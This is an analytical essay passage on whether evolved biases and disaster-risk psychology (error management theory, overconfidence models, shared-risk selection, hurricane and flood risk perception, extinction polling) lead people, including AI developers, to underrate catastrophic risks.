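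Both sides should run these experiments together and agree beforehand on the events, the exclusions and the analysis. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* suggested such a collaboration when Shah and colleagues published their criticism. The results would be more relevant to AI if the researchers also included shared risks, such as a severe pandemic, and asked people about both the danger and their own organisation's ability to prevent it.

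## Whether evolution favoured optimism, and about which dangers

Some psychologists and biologists think people are optimistic because optimism helped our ancestors survive and have children. If they are right, that is a reason to expect a real bias even where the experiments conflict. But natural selection can also favour fear. Whether it left people too calm about extinction depends on how much different mistakes harmed our ancestors.

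### Why the cheaper mistake can be the better one

Manufacturers make smoke detectors that go off too easily, because a false alarm over burnt toast is a nuisance but a missed fire can kill. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply this reasoning to the mind in what they call error management theory. People often have to act before they know the truth. If one mistake was regularly worse for our ancestors than the opposite mistake, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less serious one, even if those minds made more mistakes overall.

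Let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the extra cost of a miss, meaning a failure to respond to a real danger. Ignoring the danger costs p × M on average, while responding to it costs (1 − p) × F in needless effort. Responding is therefore the better choice whenever p is greater than

F / (F + M).

If missing a real danger and reacting to a false alarm are equally harmful, a person should act as if the danger is real when its probability is above 50 percent. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent, so the person should act as if the danger is real even when there is a 98 percent chance that it isn't.

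The physician Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle, and uses it to explain why anxiety, coughing and vomiting are so often unnecessary. In Nesse (2018), *The smoke detector principle*, an animal burns 100 calories running from a noise and loses 10,000 if a lion attacks. Nesse divides 100 by 10,000 and also gets a threshold of 1 percent. The two methods agree because the animal burns 100 calories by running even if the lion is there. If there is a lion, an animal that stays put therefore loses 9,900 more calories than one that runs, which is 99 times what it loses in a false alarm.

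An earlier paper, Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, gives the example of an impala that should flee from a noise if the chance that a lion made it is above 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights are needless, even though the impala's fear is working perfectly. That figure applies only to the faintest noises worth running from. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms would be lower.

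The same formula applies to opportunities. Suppose that asking for a favour wastes an hour if the answer is no and gains 99 hours if the answer is yes. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a yes is above 1 percent. Someone who overrates her chances will ask more often and lose little by it. But if failure loses ten times as much as success gains, she should try only if her chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Error management theory therefore predicts optimism when a failed attempt loses little compared with what success would gain, and alarm when overlooking a danger could be fatal, as in these examples from Haselton and Nettle.

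| Question | Cost of wrongly answering yes | Cost of wrongly answering no | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is that a snake? | Jumping away from a stick | A venomous bite | Alarm |
| Could this food be toxic? | Giving up a harmless food | Fatal poisoning | Alarm |
| Can I change what happens? | Some wasted effort | A lost opportunity | Optimism |

### Fear of the world and faith in oneself

The evidence for built-in alarm is fairly good. In experiments with loudspeakers that moved on cables, people judged sounds that were getting louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that were getting quieter. This is the safer mistake, since it is better to prepare for an approaching object too early than too late. Many animals, including people, will avoid a food for a long time if they were sick once after eating it. Vampire bats don't form these aversions. They drink the blood of living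 hosts, so their food is always fresh and they would gain nothing from them. This comparison is more convincing than most of the evidence, because the theory that evolution favours the safer mistake can explain where the bias is missing as well as where it occurs.

Other experiments paired pictures with electric shocks. People overestimated how often shocks went with pictures of snakes or spiders, but not with pictures of flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. Outlets are more dangerous than snakes in most modern homes, but they did not exist when our ancestors were evolving.

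There is also some evidence that people are optimistic about themselves. Over 70 surveys from nine countries show that people tend to think their own lives are getting better while life in their country is getting worse. People also think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when driving, but not when they are passengers. Haselton and Nettle conclude that a person can be a "paranoid optimist", who fears harm from outside but has too much faith in her own efforts.

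Illness is a problem for this theory. Overlooking a disease can be fatal, so people should overrate their risk of getting one, but Weinstein and others found that they underrate it. Haselton and Nettle reply that people are overrating their ability to prevent disease, and that trying in vain to avoid an illness does less harm than failing to avoid a preventable one. They cite a study of men with HIV whose unrealistic beliefs about controlling the disease seemed to motivate them to look after their health.

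This reply works only if optimism makes people take more care. Klein's review found that people who underrate their own risk tend to know less about health threats, which is not what one would expect if they were working hard to avoid them. The reply also makes the theory harder to test. If a disease counts as an outside threat when people fear it, and as a test of their own efforts when they don't, the theory will fit either result. Haselton and Nettle suggest avoiding this problem with a simulated epidemic, in which the theory predicts that people will be too afraid that others are infectious and too confident that their own precautions will work.

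Optimism may also be much older than our species. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* lists reports of it in rats, pigs, chickens, bees and fish, among other animals. But researchers have to infer an animal's expectations from its behaviour, and an animal might act boldly without expecting to succeed.

### A contest between two rivals

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) models competition between two individuals who want the same resource, worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one wins the resource. If neither claims it, neither gains anything.

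Each individual claims the resource if he thinks he is stronger than his rival. If both judged correctly, they would never fight, because the weaker one would always give way. But in the model, each overrates or underrates the other by a fixed amount, with equal probability, and can also be wrong about his own strength. Johnson and Fowler worked out which errors about one's own strength would spread through a population, either because successful individuals have more offspring or because others copy them.

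Suppose everyone misjudges a rival's strength by ten points, too high half the time and too low the other half. A man who knows his own strength will give up half the contests he would have won by less than ten points, because he overrates his rival. A man who overrates himself by ten points never gives up a contest he would win, but half the time he will challenge a rival who is between ten and twenty points stronger, which the accurate man would never do.

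In a population of people who overrate themselves by ten points, each extra claim against a slightly weaker rival brings in r. Half of these claims lead to a fight, so the average gain is r − c/2. Each extra claim against a much stronger rival leads to a lost fight and a loss of c. If these two situations are equally common, overconfidence is an advantage when r − c/2 is greater than c, that is, when r is more than 1.5 times c. This matches Johnson and Fowler's threshold. The table shows which populations are stable, meaning that individuals with a different level of confidence can't take over.

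| Value of the resource divided by cost of a fight (r/c) | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | Everyone overconfident |
| Between 0.33 and 1.5 | A mix of overconfident and underconfident individuals, or everyone accurate if misjudgements of rivals are small enough |
| Below 0.33 | Everyone underconfident, or a mix of accurate and very underconfident individuals if misjudgements are moderate |

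Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the size of the misjudgements followed a bell curve. Overconfidence spread when r/c was above about 0.7, and underconfidence spread when it was lower. Accuracy was stable only at the exact threshold between the two. The harder it was to judge a rival, the larger the bias became in either direction.

One argument, based on an evolutionary model, is that the prizes people fought over during human evolution were probably large enough to make them overconfident. *Overconfidence is universal?* describes this as speculation, since the model produces underconfidence just as readily. Nobody knows what our ancestors' fights cost them compared with what they won. The paper also reports tests in four populations, where overconfidence varied with the subject matter, people's knowledge of the task and the incentives. Evolution may therefore have given people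 a level of confidence that varies with circumstances, not a fixed one.

Overconfidence may leave people worse off even where it spreads. It spreads because it helps individuals against their rivals, but a population of overconfident people can have more fights than one of people who judge themselves accurately. In simulations of wars between states, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011, *Fortune Favours the Bold*) similarly found that overconfident states came to outnumber accurate ones, although overconfidence makes wars more frequent and more damaging.

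Johnson and Fowler apply their model to natural disasters, climate change and new technologies. Because the bias grows with uncertainty, they expect overconfidence "in precisely the most dangerous of scenarios", provided that the prize is large enough compared with the harm from competing for it. But the uncertainty in the model is about a rival's strength, not about whether the prize itself is deadly, so the model doesn't directly support the view that AI developers underrate catastrophe. *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* also takes the model beyond contests between rivals when it uses it to help explain why people underrate their risk of disease, since a virus won't back down as a rival might.

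The model fits a race between AI labs better. Each lab wants a large prize and isn't sure how strong its rivals are, so it might well overrate its chances of winning. This wouldn't show that the lab also underrates the danger of what it is building. If competing could cause a catastrophe, the harm might far outweigh the prize, and the model would then favour underconfidence. Other models produce optimism about different things. *Evolution of a theory of mind*, for instance, describes optimism about how other people will behave.

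### Bold action without false belief

In Johnson and Fowler's model, an overconfident man behaves exactly like a man who judges his own strength accurately but follows a bolder rule. A man who overrates himself by ten points claims the resource in the same cases as a man who knows his strength and claims it whenever his rival seems less than ten points stronger. They would win and lose the same fights and have the same number of children, although only the first man is wrong about his strength.

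Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, criticise models of this kind for paying too little attention to the difference between a bias in belief and a bias in the outcome. Natural selection depends on what animals do, so it can favour bold action without favouring false belief. Johnson and Fowler accept that, under certain assumptions, the individuals in their model act as if they had weighed the risks correctly. They suggest that evolution may have produced overconfidence because it is a simpler way to get the same behaviour.

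The same problem affects error management theory. Haselton and Nettle count a person as believing there is a snake if she behaves or reasons as if there were one. On this definition, anyone who jumps away from a stick has a false belief. But she may know it is probably a stick and jump just in case, as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

McKay and Efferson, who tried to refine the theory, separate biases in behaviour from biases in belief. They point out that the theory can explain false beliefs only if it also assumes that people have a limited ability to form beliefs in the way Bayes' theorem requires. Someone who could estimate the odds correctly and weigh them against the harm each mistake would do would have no need to exaggerate. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, defend biases as a good solution for a mind with such limits. This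 defence is easier to accept for a person who has half a second to react to a snake than for an investor who has three months and a team of analysts.

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, asked whether evolution has ever favoured a false belief because the belief itself was useful. A good alarm system will produce many false beliefs, such as that burnt toast is a house fire, but these are only by-products of a useful system. Of the candidates McKay and Dennett considered, only positive illusions qualified. These are people's overly favourable beliefs about themselves, their future or their control over events. A sick man who overrates his chances of recovery, for example, may take better care of himself as a result.

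The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the psychologist Steven Jay Lynn (2010) disagreed with McKay and Dennett. They think that useful false beliefs are common, but that the case for positive illusions is weak. Some other commentators doubted that there was convincing evidence for any useful false belief. In their reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett took a position between these doubters and the commentators who thought the evidence was obvious.

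To show that the sick man's illusion is useful, we would have to compare him with a man who knows the true odds and tries just as hard because he badly wants to live. The illusion helps if knowing the odds makes people give up. This is plausible, since people do lose heart, but it depends on human motivation and doesn't follow from how much harm each of the two mistakes does.

Even if evolution made people bold about new ventures, the boldness of people in the AI industry doesn't show that they misjudge the risks. An investor may back a company while correctly believing that it has a 5 percent chance of success, because she will come out ahead on average if success would return 100 times her stake. Her decision would look the same if she wrongly believed the chance was 50 percent.

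### When everyone shares the same luck

In the snake example, one person's bad luck has no effect on anyone else's, but with a shared risk, a single event can kill a whole population.

Suppose a type of individual takes a gamble in every generation that multiplies its numbers by 1.2 with probability 0.9 and brings death with probability 0.1. If each individual's outcome is independent, about a tenth of them die each time, but the population still grows by 8 percent a generation (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08) and is 4.7 times as large after 20 generations.

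If all the gamblers share one draw, their population grows by 20 percent in each good generation and dies out in the first bad one. Its chance of surviving 20 generations is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Its expected size by then is still 4.7 times the original, but this figure averages a 12 percent chance of growing 38-fold with an 88 percent chance of extinction. Over 100 generations, the chance of survival falls to about 1 in 38,000. A cautious type that refused the gamble and grew by 1 percent a generation would almost certainly outlast this population, although gamblers whose draws were independent would soon outnumber it.

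The economist Arthur Robson worked out the general result. In Robson (1996), *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, the type that natural selection favours is more willing to take an independent risk than one that is shared by everybody. Robson (2001), *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the formula for a type's long-run growth rate:

growth rate = Σ πₛ ln(mₛ)

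Here πₛ is the probability of a kind of year, such as a drought, and mₛ is the average number of offspring per individual in such a year. Luck that affects individuals independently averages out within each year, before the logarithm is taken, while luck that they share makes mₛ vary from year to year. The logarithm gives extra weight to very bad years. If everyone dies in one kind of year, mₛ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so no amount of growth in good years can make up for it.

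A shared disaster can have this effect even if some people survive it. Suppose that each generation has a 90 percent chance of growing by 20 percent and a 10 percent chance of being cut to a tenth of its size. If everyone shares the same outcome, the growth rate is 0.9 × ln 1.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.066, and the population shrinks by about 6 percent a generation in the long run. If individuals faced the same odds independently, the population would grow by 9 percent a generation.

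Heller and Nehama describe extra caution about shared risks as a general result in this field. In an informal post, *Evolved Preferences* (1997), the economist Robin Hanson suggested that this caution might explain why people seem less concerned about car accidents and heart attacks than about ecological collapse, war or plague. On this view, people would be especially afraid of an AI catastrophe. That would fit better with the claim that people err more through fear than through optimism. But Robson's result concerns which risks people will accept, not how likely they think the risks are. Someone could estimate the chance of a plague correctly and still do far more to avoid it than to avoid an equally deadly risk that struck people independently.

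The result also does not mean that everyone should worry about rare disasters. Robson describes squirrels that gather nuts for winters of unpredictable length. Gathering is dangerous, so a squirrel that gathers enough for a long winter has a 50 percent chance of surviving the autumn. One that gathers enough only for a short winter has a 75 percent chance, but it will die if the winter is long. The first long winter will kill all the squirrels if none has prepared for it, but if they all prepare, half of them will die every autumn preparing for an event that rarely happens.

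In the type that grows fastest, only some squirrels prepare for a long winter. When long winters are rare enough, the best share to prepare is three times the probability of a long winter. If one winter in 100 is long, 3 percent should prepare, and the other 97 percent should behave as if long winters didn't exist.

The cautious 3 percent of squirrels are useful because they survive the long winter and rebuild the population. The few people who worry about extinction could not do the same, because nobody would survive it, however well they had prepared. They could help only by preventing it.

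### A danger that no ancestor met

Natural selection can make people afraid of a danger only if some of them survive it and others don't. Famines and epidemics must have killed some groups and spared others many times. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody has inherited a fear of it from survivors.

Even disasters that recur may be too rare for evolution to favour caution about them. Suppose that careless people have 1 percent more descendants in each generation than careful people, until a disaster comes that only careful people survive. If the disaster takes 1,000 generations to arrive, or roughly 25,000 years, the ratio of careless to careful people will have grown by a factor of about 21,000, and there may be no careful people left. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* treats sudden disasters separately from changes in the environment that affect birth and death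 rates, so a fear of bad harvests need not come with an equally strong fear of sudden ruin.

A new danger can still set off an old fear if it looks like something our ancestors had reason to avoid. PauseAI's argument that AI triggers no such fear fits the experiments with snakes and electrical outlets. But Haselton and Nettle also describe a readiness to see hostile intentions. A person who finds twigs in a suspiciously neat pattern is safer assuming that someone put them there. People who watch films of moving circles and squares find it hard not to see the shapes as chasing or escaping. Other people may have been the greatest threat to our ancestors, and an AI system that talks and makes plans resembles a hostile stranger much more than an electrical outlet does. People may therefore fear AI too much when they think of it as a scheming enemy, and too little when they think of it as software.

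Developers could also be too optimistic because their situation differs from the ones in which optimism evolved. A hunter who tracked an animal in vain usually lost only an afternoon, so it made sense to be hopeful. The same optimism in an AI developer whose project could kill everyone no longer suits how bad failure would be. Johnson and Fowler similarly think overconfidence may have outlasted the conditions that made it useful.

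This is the most persuasive evolutionary argument that developers underrate the risk of catastrophe, but it assumes that evolution gave them false beliefs and not just a willingness to take risks. It also assumes that they see a catastrophe as a possible failure of their own work. If they see it as an outside threat, error management theory predicts that they will overrate the risk. The evolutionary models therefore show how people could come to underrate the risk of extinction, but they do not show that people underrate it.

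The theory predicts more clearly that a developer will think a system is safer when her own lab builds it, since it holds that people trust their own efforts too much and fear other people's. Researchers could test this by showing developers a detailed description of an AI system and its safeguards, and telling half that it came from their own lab and half that it came from a rival. If the developers who thought the system was their own lab's gave lower estimates of the danger, that would fit the theory, although loyalty to an employer could also explain it. If the two groups' estimates were the same, the idea that developers have an evolved faith in their own work would lose much of its support.

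## How people judge rare and distant disasters

Floods, hurricanes and earthquakes are rare in any one place, but they happen often enough overall for researchers to compare residents' expectations with experts' calculations. This makes them a better guide than evolutionary models to whether people underestimate the risk of disaster. The evidence is mixed, because people sometimes treat a small chance as if it were several times larger and sometimes as if it were zero, depending partly on how they learned about it.

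### Reading the odds

People who read that something has a small chance of happening usually give that chance too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured this with 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and fixed sums of money. The median student thought a 1 percent chance of losing $400 was as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the gamble loses only $4 on average. A 1 percent chance of losing $200 seemed as bad as a certain loss of $3, although that gamble loses $2 on average.

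Tversky and Kahneman summarised these choices with a weighting function. It converts a stated probability, p, into a decision weight, w(p), which is how much the outcome counts in the person's choice. For losses, the function is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

If δ (delta) were 1, every weight would equal its probability. The median student's δ was 0.69. For a 1 percent chance, p^δ is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^δ is 0.9931, so the weight is 0.0417 / 1.0348^1.449, or about 0.04. A 1 percent chance of the loss therefore gets about the weight that a 4 percent chance should get. The table gives other values.

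| Stated chance of a loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

A person can give a risk too much weight without overestimating its probability, for example by overpaying for insurance against a fire she knows is unlikely.

The weighting function fits people's choices well only between about 5 and 95 percent, so even the figure for a 1 percent chance is an extrapolation. For a one-in-a-million chance, the function gives a weight 72 times the probability itself, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether, so their theory doesn't predict how people will treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction.

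### Learning from experience

People learn about most everyday dangers from experience rather than printed odds, and this can lead them to give rare events too little weight instead of too much. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real money.

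In one problem, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Among students who had read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had learned by pressing buttons and seeing the outcomes.

The people who pressed buttons stopped after a median of 15 presses per problem, so many of them never saw the large loss or saw it too rarely. Across all the problems, 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability.

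Small samples lead most people to underestimate rare risks. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, someone who watches for 20 years has an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of never seeing one. The 18 percent who see at least one may conclude that the annual risk is 5 percent or more. If everyone took the frequency they had seen as the true risk, the average estimate would be right, but about four in five people would think there was no danger.

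Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents disagree about vaccines partly because parents read about the risks, whereas doctors also draw on their own experience. A parent may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination, while her doctor has vaccinated hundreds of children and never seen this happen.

Experience can also override odds that people have read. People who choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 prefer the certain loss at first. After a few rounds of seeing the results, they come to prefer the gamble.

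Researchers still disagree about whether people underweight rare events even when they have seen them as often as the true odds predict. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an objection by Craig Fox and Liat Hadar, who argued that small samples explain why people who learned the odds by pressing buttons chose differently from people who read them. If so, the people pressing buttons were responding sensibly to misleading evidence.

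In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people to compare how people choose when they read the odds and when they learn them from experience. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference, but some of it remained when people's samples closely matched the true odds. However, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the difference reversed once they controlled for sampling biases.

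This disagreement matters less for human extinction, because nobody has experienced it. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience two "powerful but imperfect teachers of risk". From experience, people can learn only that extinction hasn't happened yet, which would be true of any surviving civilisation, however much danger it had been in.

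### In the path of a hurricane

*The Dynamics of Hurricane Risk Perception* (Meyer, Baker and colleagues, 2014) reports telephone surveys of American coastal residents, conducted as hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached in 2012. The residents overestimated the chance that hurricane-force winds would hit their homes but underestimated the damage such winds could do.

*Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* (Milch, Broad and colleagues, 2018) compares these surveys with two from earlier storms. On average, people in the path of Isaac and Sandy put the chance of hurricane-force winds at about five times the scientists' estimate. Yet only 13 percent of those facing Isaac and 17 percent of those facing Sandy expected any personal harm.

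This apparent optimism may not be real. If residents took "harm" to mean injury, 17 percent may have been too many, since Sandy's flooding killed 43 people in New York, a city of millions.

Their clearest mistake was underestimating the danger of flooding. It was the main threat to the people in these surveys, but 40 percent of those who faced Isaac from within 500 feet of water thought their main risk was wind. Robert Meyer told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that this made many people prepare for the wrong disaster. Staying indoors is sensible in a high wind but can be fatal in a flood. People had also bought only enough food for the night of the storm, though they might be without power for two weeks.

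Someone who isn't prone to wishful thinking could make these mistakes, because official warnings grade hurricanes by wind speed and few people know how far their house stands above sea level. If the problem is ignorance, a forecast of how deep the water will be in a person's own living room should change what they do, whereas an optimist may find a reason why the forecast doesn't apply to them.

Some residents knew what to do and put it off. Before officials ordered evacuations for Sandy, almost 60 percent of people in threatened areas said they would leave, but fewer than 40 percent said so after the orders came. Milch and colleagues think leaving seemed like a good idea until people had to work out where to go and how to get there. When researchers asked people facing Irene and Isaac why they hadn't put up storm shutters, more than half said it was too soon.

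At most 10 percent of calls in these surveys led to a completed interview, so the participants may not have been typical. People who had already left also couldn't answer a home telephone, which could make residents look less willing to leave than they were. But the researchers saw no noticeable fall in the number of people at home after the evacuation orders, which suggests that few had left.

### The chance of a flood and the damage it would do

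Six months after Hurricane Sandy, more than 1,000 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York estimated how often their home would flood and how much repairs would cost. In *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015) compared these estimates with a model based on 549 simulated storms. Most homeowners overestimated the chance of a flood and underestimated the damage.

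The homeowners' estimates varied little by flood zone. In the zone that official maps rate as safest, 49 percent thought the chance of a flood was above 1 percent a year, compared with 46 percent in the most dangerous zone. The average chance according to the model was 0.08 percent in the safest zone and 2.66 percent in the most dangerous. About 70 percent of the homeowners had suffered damage from Sandy, and those who had been flooded more often gave higher estimates.

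The average answer was one flood every 72 years, while the model's average was one every 50. By this measure, people seem to have underestimated the risk, though averaging the number of years gives little weight to the highest estimates of risk. Suppose one owner expects a flood every 10 years and another expects one every 190 years. Their average is one every 100 years, but the average of their yearly probabilities is 5.3 percent, or about one flood every 19 years.

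Overestimating a disaster's likelihood and underestimating its damage can partly cancel out. A property owner who thinks a flood is three times as likely as it is, but half as destructive, would overestimate her expected loss by 50 percent if she multiplied the two figures. In that case, her errors wouldn't explain a failure to prepare.

Many people may not multiply a disaster's probability by the damage it would do. In a survey by Botzen and colleagues, 28 percent said that the chance of a flood was too low to be concerned about. Once people have dismissed a danger as too unlikely, they have little reason to ask how much damage it would do. Those respondents also tended to expect less damage than others did. Botzen and colleagues note that their results are correlations, so expecting little damage may lead people to dismiss a danger, or the reverse.

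### How long fear lasts

A disaster can reduce optimism for a while. *Optimistic bias in relation to preparedness for earthquakes* (Spittal, McClure and colleagues, 2005) describes a study in which Jerry Burger and Michelle Palmer questioned students after the 1989 earthquake in northern California. Three days after the earthquake, the students were less inclined than usual to think a natural disaster was more likely to hurt other people than themselves. Three months later, their optimism had returned.

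Marie Helweg-Larsen got a different result after the 1994 earthquake in Northridge, near Los Angeles. Over five months, people remained optimistic about other misfortunes but did not think they were less likely than others to be injured in an earthquake. She suggested the results differed because Burger and Palmer had asked about natural disasters in general, including floods and storms. An earthquake survivor could fear another earthquake and still feel safe from floods. If she is right, Burger and Palmer's study doesn't show that people quickly forget the kind of disaster they have lived through.

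Spittal and colleagues studied 358 people in Wellington, New Zealand, where a major earthquake on the city's main fault has about a 10 percent chance of happening in any 50-year period. The last major earthquake to affect the city had been in 1855. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the table shows their average answers about themselves and about an acquaintance.

| | Themselves | Acquaintance |
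|---|---|---|
| How prepared they are | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| How likely an earthquake is to harm them | 4.29 | 4.42 |
| How likely it is to damage their property | 5.38 | 4.20 |

People thought they were better prepared and slightly safer than an acquaintance, but that their own homes were much more at risk. General wishful thinking should have made them hopeful about their homes too. Some of their confidence was also justified, since those who thought they were better prepared had taken more precautions.

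Quiet years seem to make people more hopeful. Milch and colleagues cite a study by Craig Trumbo and others, which found that people's sense of danger from hurricanes fell and their comparative optimism rose during the three calm years after the 2005 season, when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. People whose homes escaped damage in an earlier hurricane also tend to underestimate the chance of damage in the next one, even if they were just lucky. Organisations can misread near misses in the same way.

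People can remain optimistic about their risk even after a disaster strikes their community. Nautilus reports that after a tornado hit Iowa City in 2006, residents, including people from the damaged neighbourhoods, still thought they were less likely than the average person to suffer in a future one. But when an event is rare, people who judge their risk accurately can also appear to show this kind of comparative optimism.

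### Why people drop their flood insurance

Insurance is useful evidence because people have to pay for it. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, examined every policy in the main American flood insurance scheme from 2001 to 2009 and found that the median new policy lasted only two to four years.

Meyer told Knowledge at Wharton that many Americans bought flood insurance after Katrina and that a large proportion of them cancelled it about a year later. He thinks people learn by trial and error and come to see the premium as wasted money. This resembles the button experiment on a larger scale. Even a home with a 1 in 50 chance of flooding each year has about an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of going ten years without a flood.

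Homeowners who drop their flood insurance may not be underrating the danger. They may have moved or be unable to afford the premium. Collier, Huber and colleagues (2019) studied American homes that had flooded repeatedly, which made up 1 percent of policies but at least a quarter of claims. When Congress began to phase out subsidised premiums for these homes, about one in four owners stopped insuring.

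These owners almost certainly knew that their homes flooded. Even without the subsidy, their premiums would only about match the insurer's expected payouts to them, which is a good bargain for anyone who wants to avoid a large loss. Some may have underestimated their future losses, and others may not have had the money. Either reason could explain why they left when the price rose.

Another reason to go without insurance is that someone else may pay for the damage. An owner who expects the government to rebuild her home has less to gain from a policy, even if she estimates the flood risk correctly. The same is true of an owner with a large mortgage and few other assets, who can stop paying after a flood and leave the bank with the ruined house. Consistent with this, Americans buy more flood insurance when they own a larger share of their home's value.

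The law also influences who keeps a policy. Banks often require flood insurance for mortgages in the most dangerous areas, and the magazine Resources suggests that this rule and the higher risk explain why people there keep their policies longer. In 2019 only 3.9 percent of homes in the continental United States had a policy from the federal scheme, according to Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021), although many policies were underpriced. Most of the other homes presumably faced little danger, so the low figure is weak evidence of optimism.

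To learn whether owners drop flood insurance because they are optimistic or because they expect aid, researchers could ask them to estimate their flood risk, the likely damage and the aid they would receive. Optimistic owners would probably underestimate their risk even after seeing figures for their own address, but still advise a neighbour with the same risk to stay insured. Owners who expect aid would probably advise the neighbour to drop the policy too.

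Some of these motives apply to AI better than others. A company might neglect the risk of a moderate disaster because it expects the state to rescue it, but no one could rescue it after human extinction. Cost is a more relevant motive, since an AI company that delays a product gives up money now to avoid a disaster that may never come.

### One's own street and the rest of the world

People often expect worse for the world than for themselves. In a 2009 study of attitudes to the environment in 18 countries, Robert Gifford and colleagues found that people generally thought environmental conditions would get worse and that conditions were worse in the world as a whole than in their own area.

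Tali Sharot, whose experiments on how people update their beliefs helped make optimism bias well known, notes that people can be optimistic about their own lives while being pessimistic about society. She cites a 2007 survey in which 76 percent of people were optimistic about their own family's future, while 70 percent thought families in general were less successful than in their parents' day. The surveys that Haselton and Nettle collected show the same contrast.

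Gifford's participants may have been right to expect environmental decline. His study compared their views of different places and times, and didn't check their forecasts against outcomes. Such pessimism also doesn't show that people overestimate the risk of extinction, because someone can expect dirtier rivers and more crime without thinking that humanity will die out.

The difference between description and experience may explain part of the contrast. People know their own street from living there, and on most days nothing terrible happens. They know the rest of the world mainly from the news, which reports its disasters. A woman who has never seen a flood in her town may see dozens of accurate flood reports on television each year. Meyer notes that such images can leave people worried about earthquakes in general but convinced that they happen elsewhere, in Chile or Japan.

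People may feel safe from extinction because it seems far off in time, even though they can't expect it to happen only somewhere else. Milch and colleagues cite research suggesting that people think about distant events abstractly and give less weight to their consequences.

People can care less about a distant disaster without thinking it unlikely. A city council may expect the sea to rise and still postpone its flood barriers every year because that year's budget is tight. People can also misjudge how a small yearly risk adds up. A 1 percent chance of flooding each year becomes a 26 percent chance over a 30-year mortgage. For this reason, Botzen and colleagues advise officials to quote risks over longer periods.

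### Asking the public about extinction

Polls on AI often ask whether people are worried, which doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. In 2025 about four in ten Americans told the polling company YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Someone could reasonably give that answer whether she put the chance at 50 percent or 1 percent.

People's estimates of a rare disaster's probability can depend on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The typical answer was a few percent when people could write any percentage, but below one in a million when they chose from a scale that included very small odds, with examples of rare events for comparison.

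Changing the form of the question changed the answer more than ten-thousandfold. People who think extinction very unlikely may write 1 or 5 percent because they seldom use smaller figures. But a scale full of tiny odds may also lead them to think that a sensible answer must be tiny. The public seems more worried than many forecasters on one version and almost unconcerned on the other, so neither answer can show whether people overrate or underrate the danger.

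To interpret such answers, pollsters could ask the same people, in the same format, about rare events whose frequency is known, such as lightning strikes. If someone puts her yearly chance of being struck at 2 percent, we learn little from her estimate of 2 percent for an AI catastrophe. Pollsters could also ask people to rank several causes of extinction, such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. A ranking wouldn't measure the size of any risk, but it would depend less on how people use very small numbers.

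### When people underrate a disaster and what they do about it

People are most likely to underrate a disaster when they have lived near the danger for a long time and nothing has happened. They are also likely to underrate the harm if it would take a form they haven't experienced, such as a flood when they were expecting wind. They tend to overrate the chance of a disaster soon after one has struck them, and to give a small chance too much weight when they read about it.

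People who build AI have years of uneventful experience with it, while much of the public knows the danger only from description. This would tend to make developers calmer than the public even if neither group engaged in wishful thinking. But many developers have read the arguments for danger, and a developer whose own system had recently caused serious harm might become more worried than the public. To show optimism bias, researchers would need to find that developers remain calmer than outsiders who have seen the same test results and accident reports.

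People who think a disaster is likely don't always prepare for it either. Among people in Hurricane Sandy's path who had suffered hurricane damage before, only 13 percent owned any window protection, compared with 59 percent in Hurricane Isaac's path, perhaps because Isaac's track resembled Katrina's. Probability neglect can lead people to demand costly precautions against tiny risks, but many of these residents had done little about a danger they knew.

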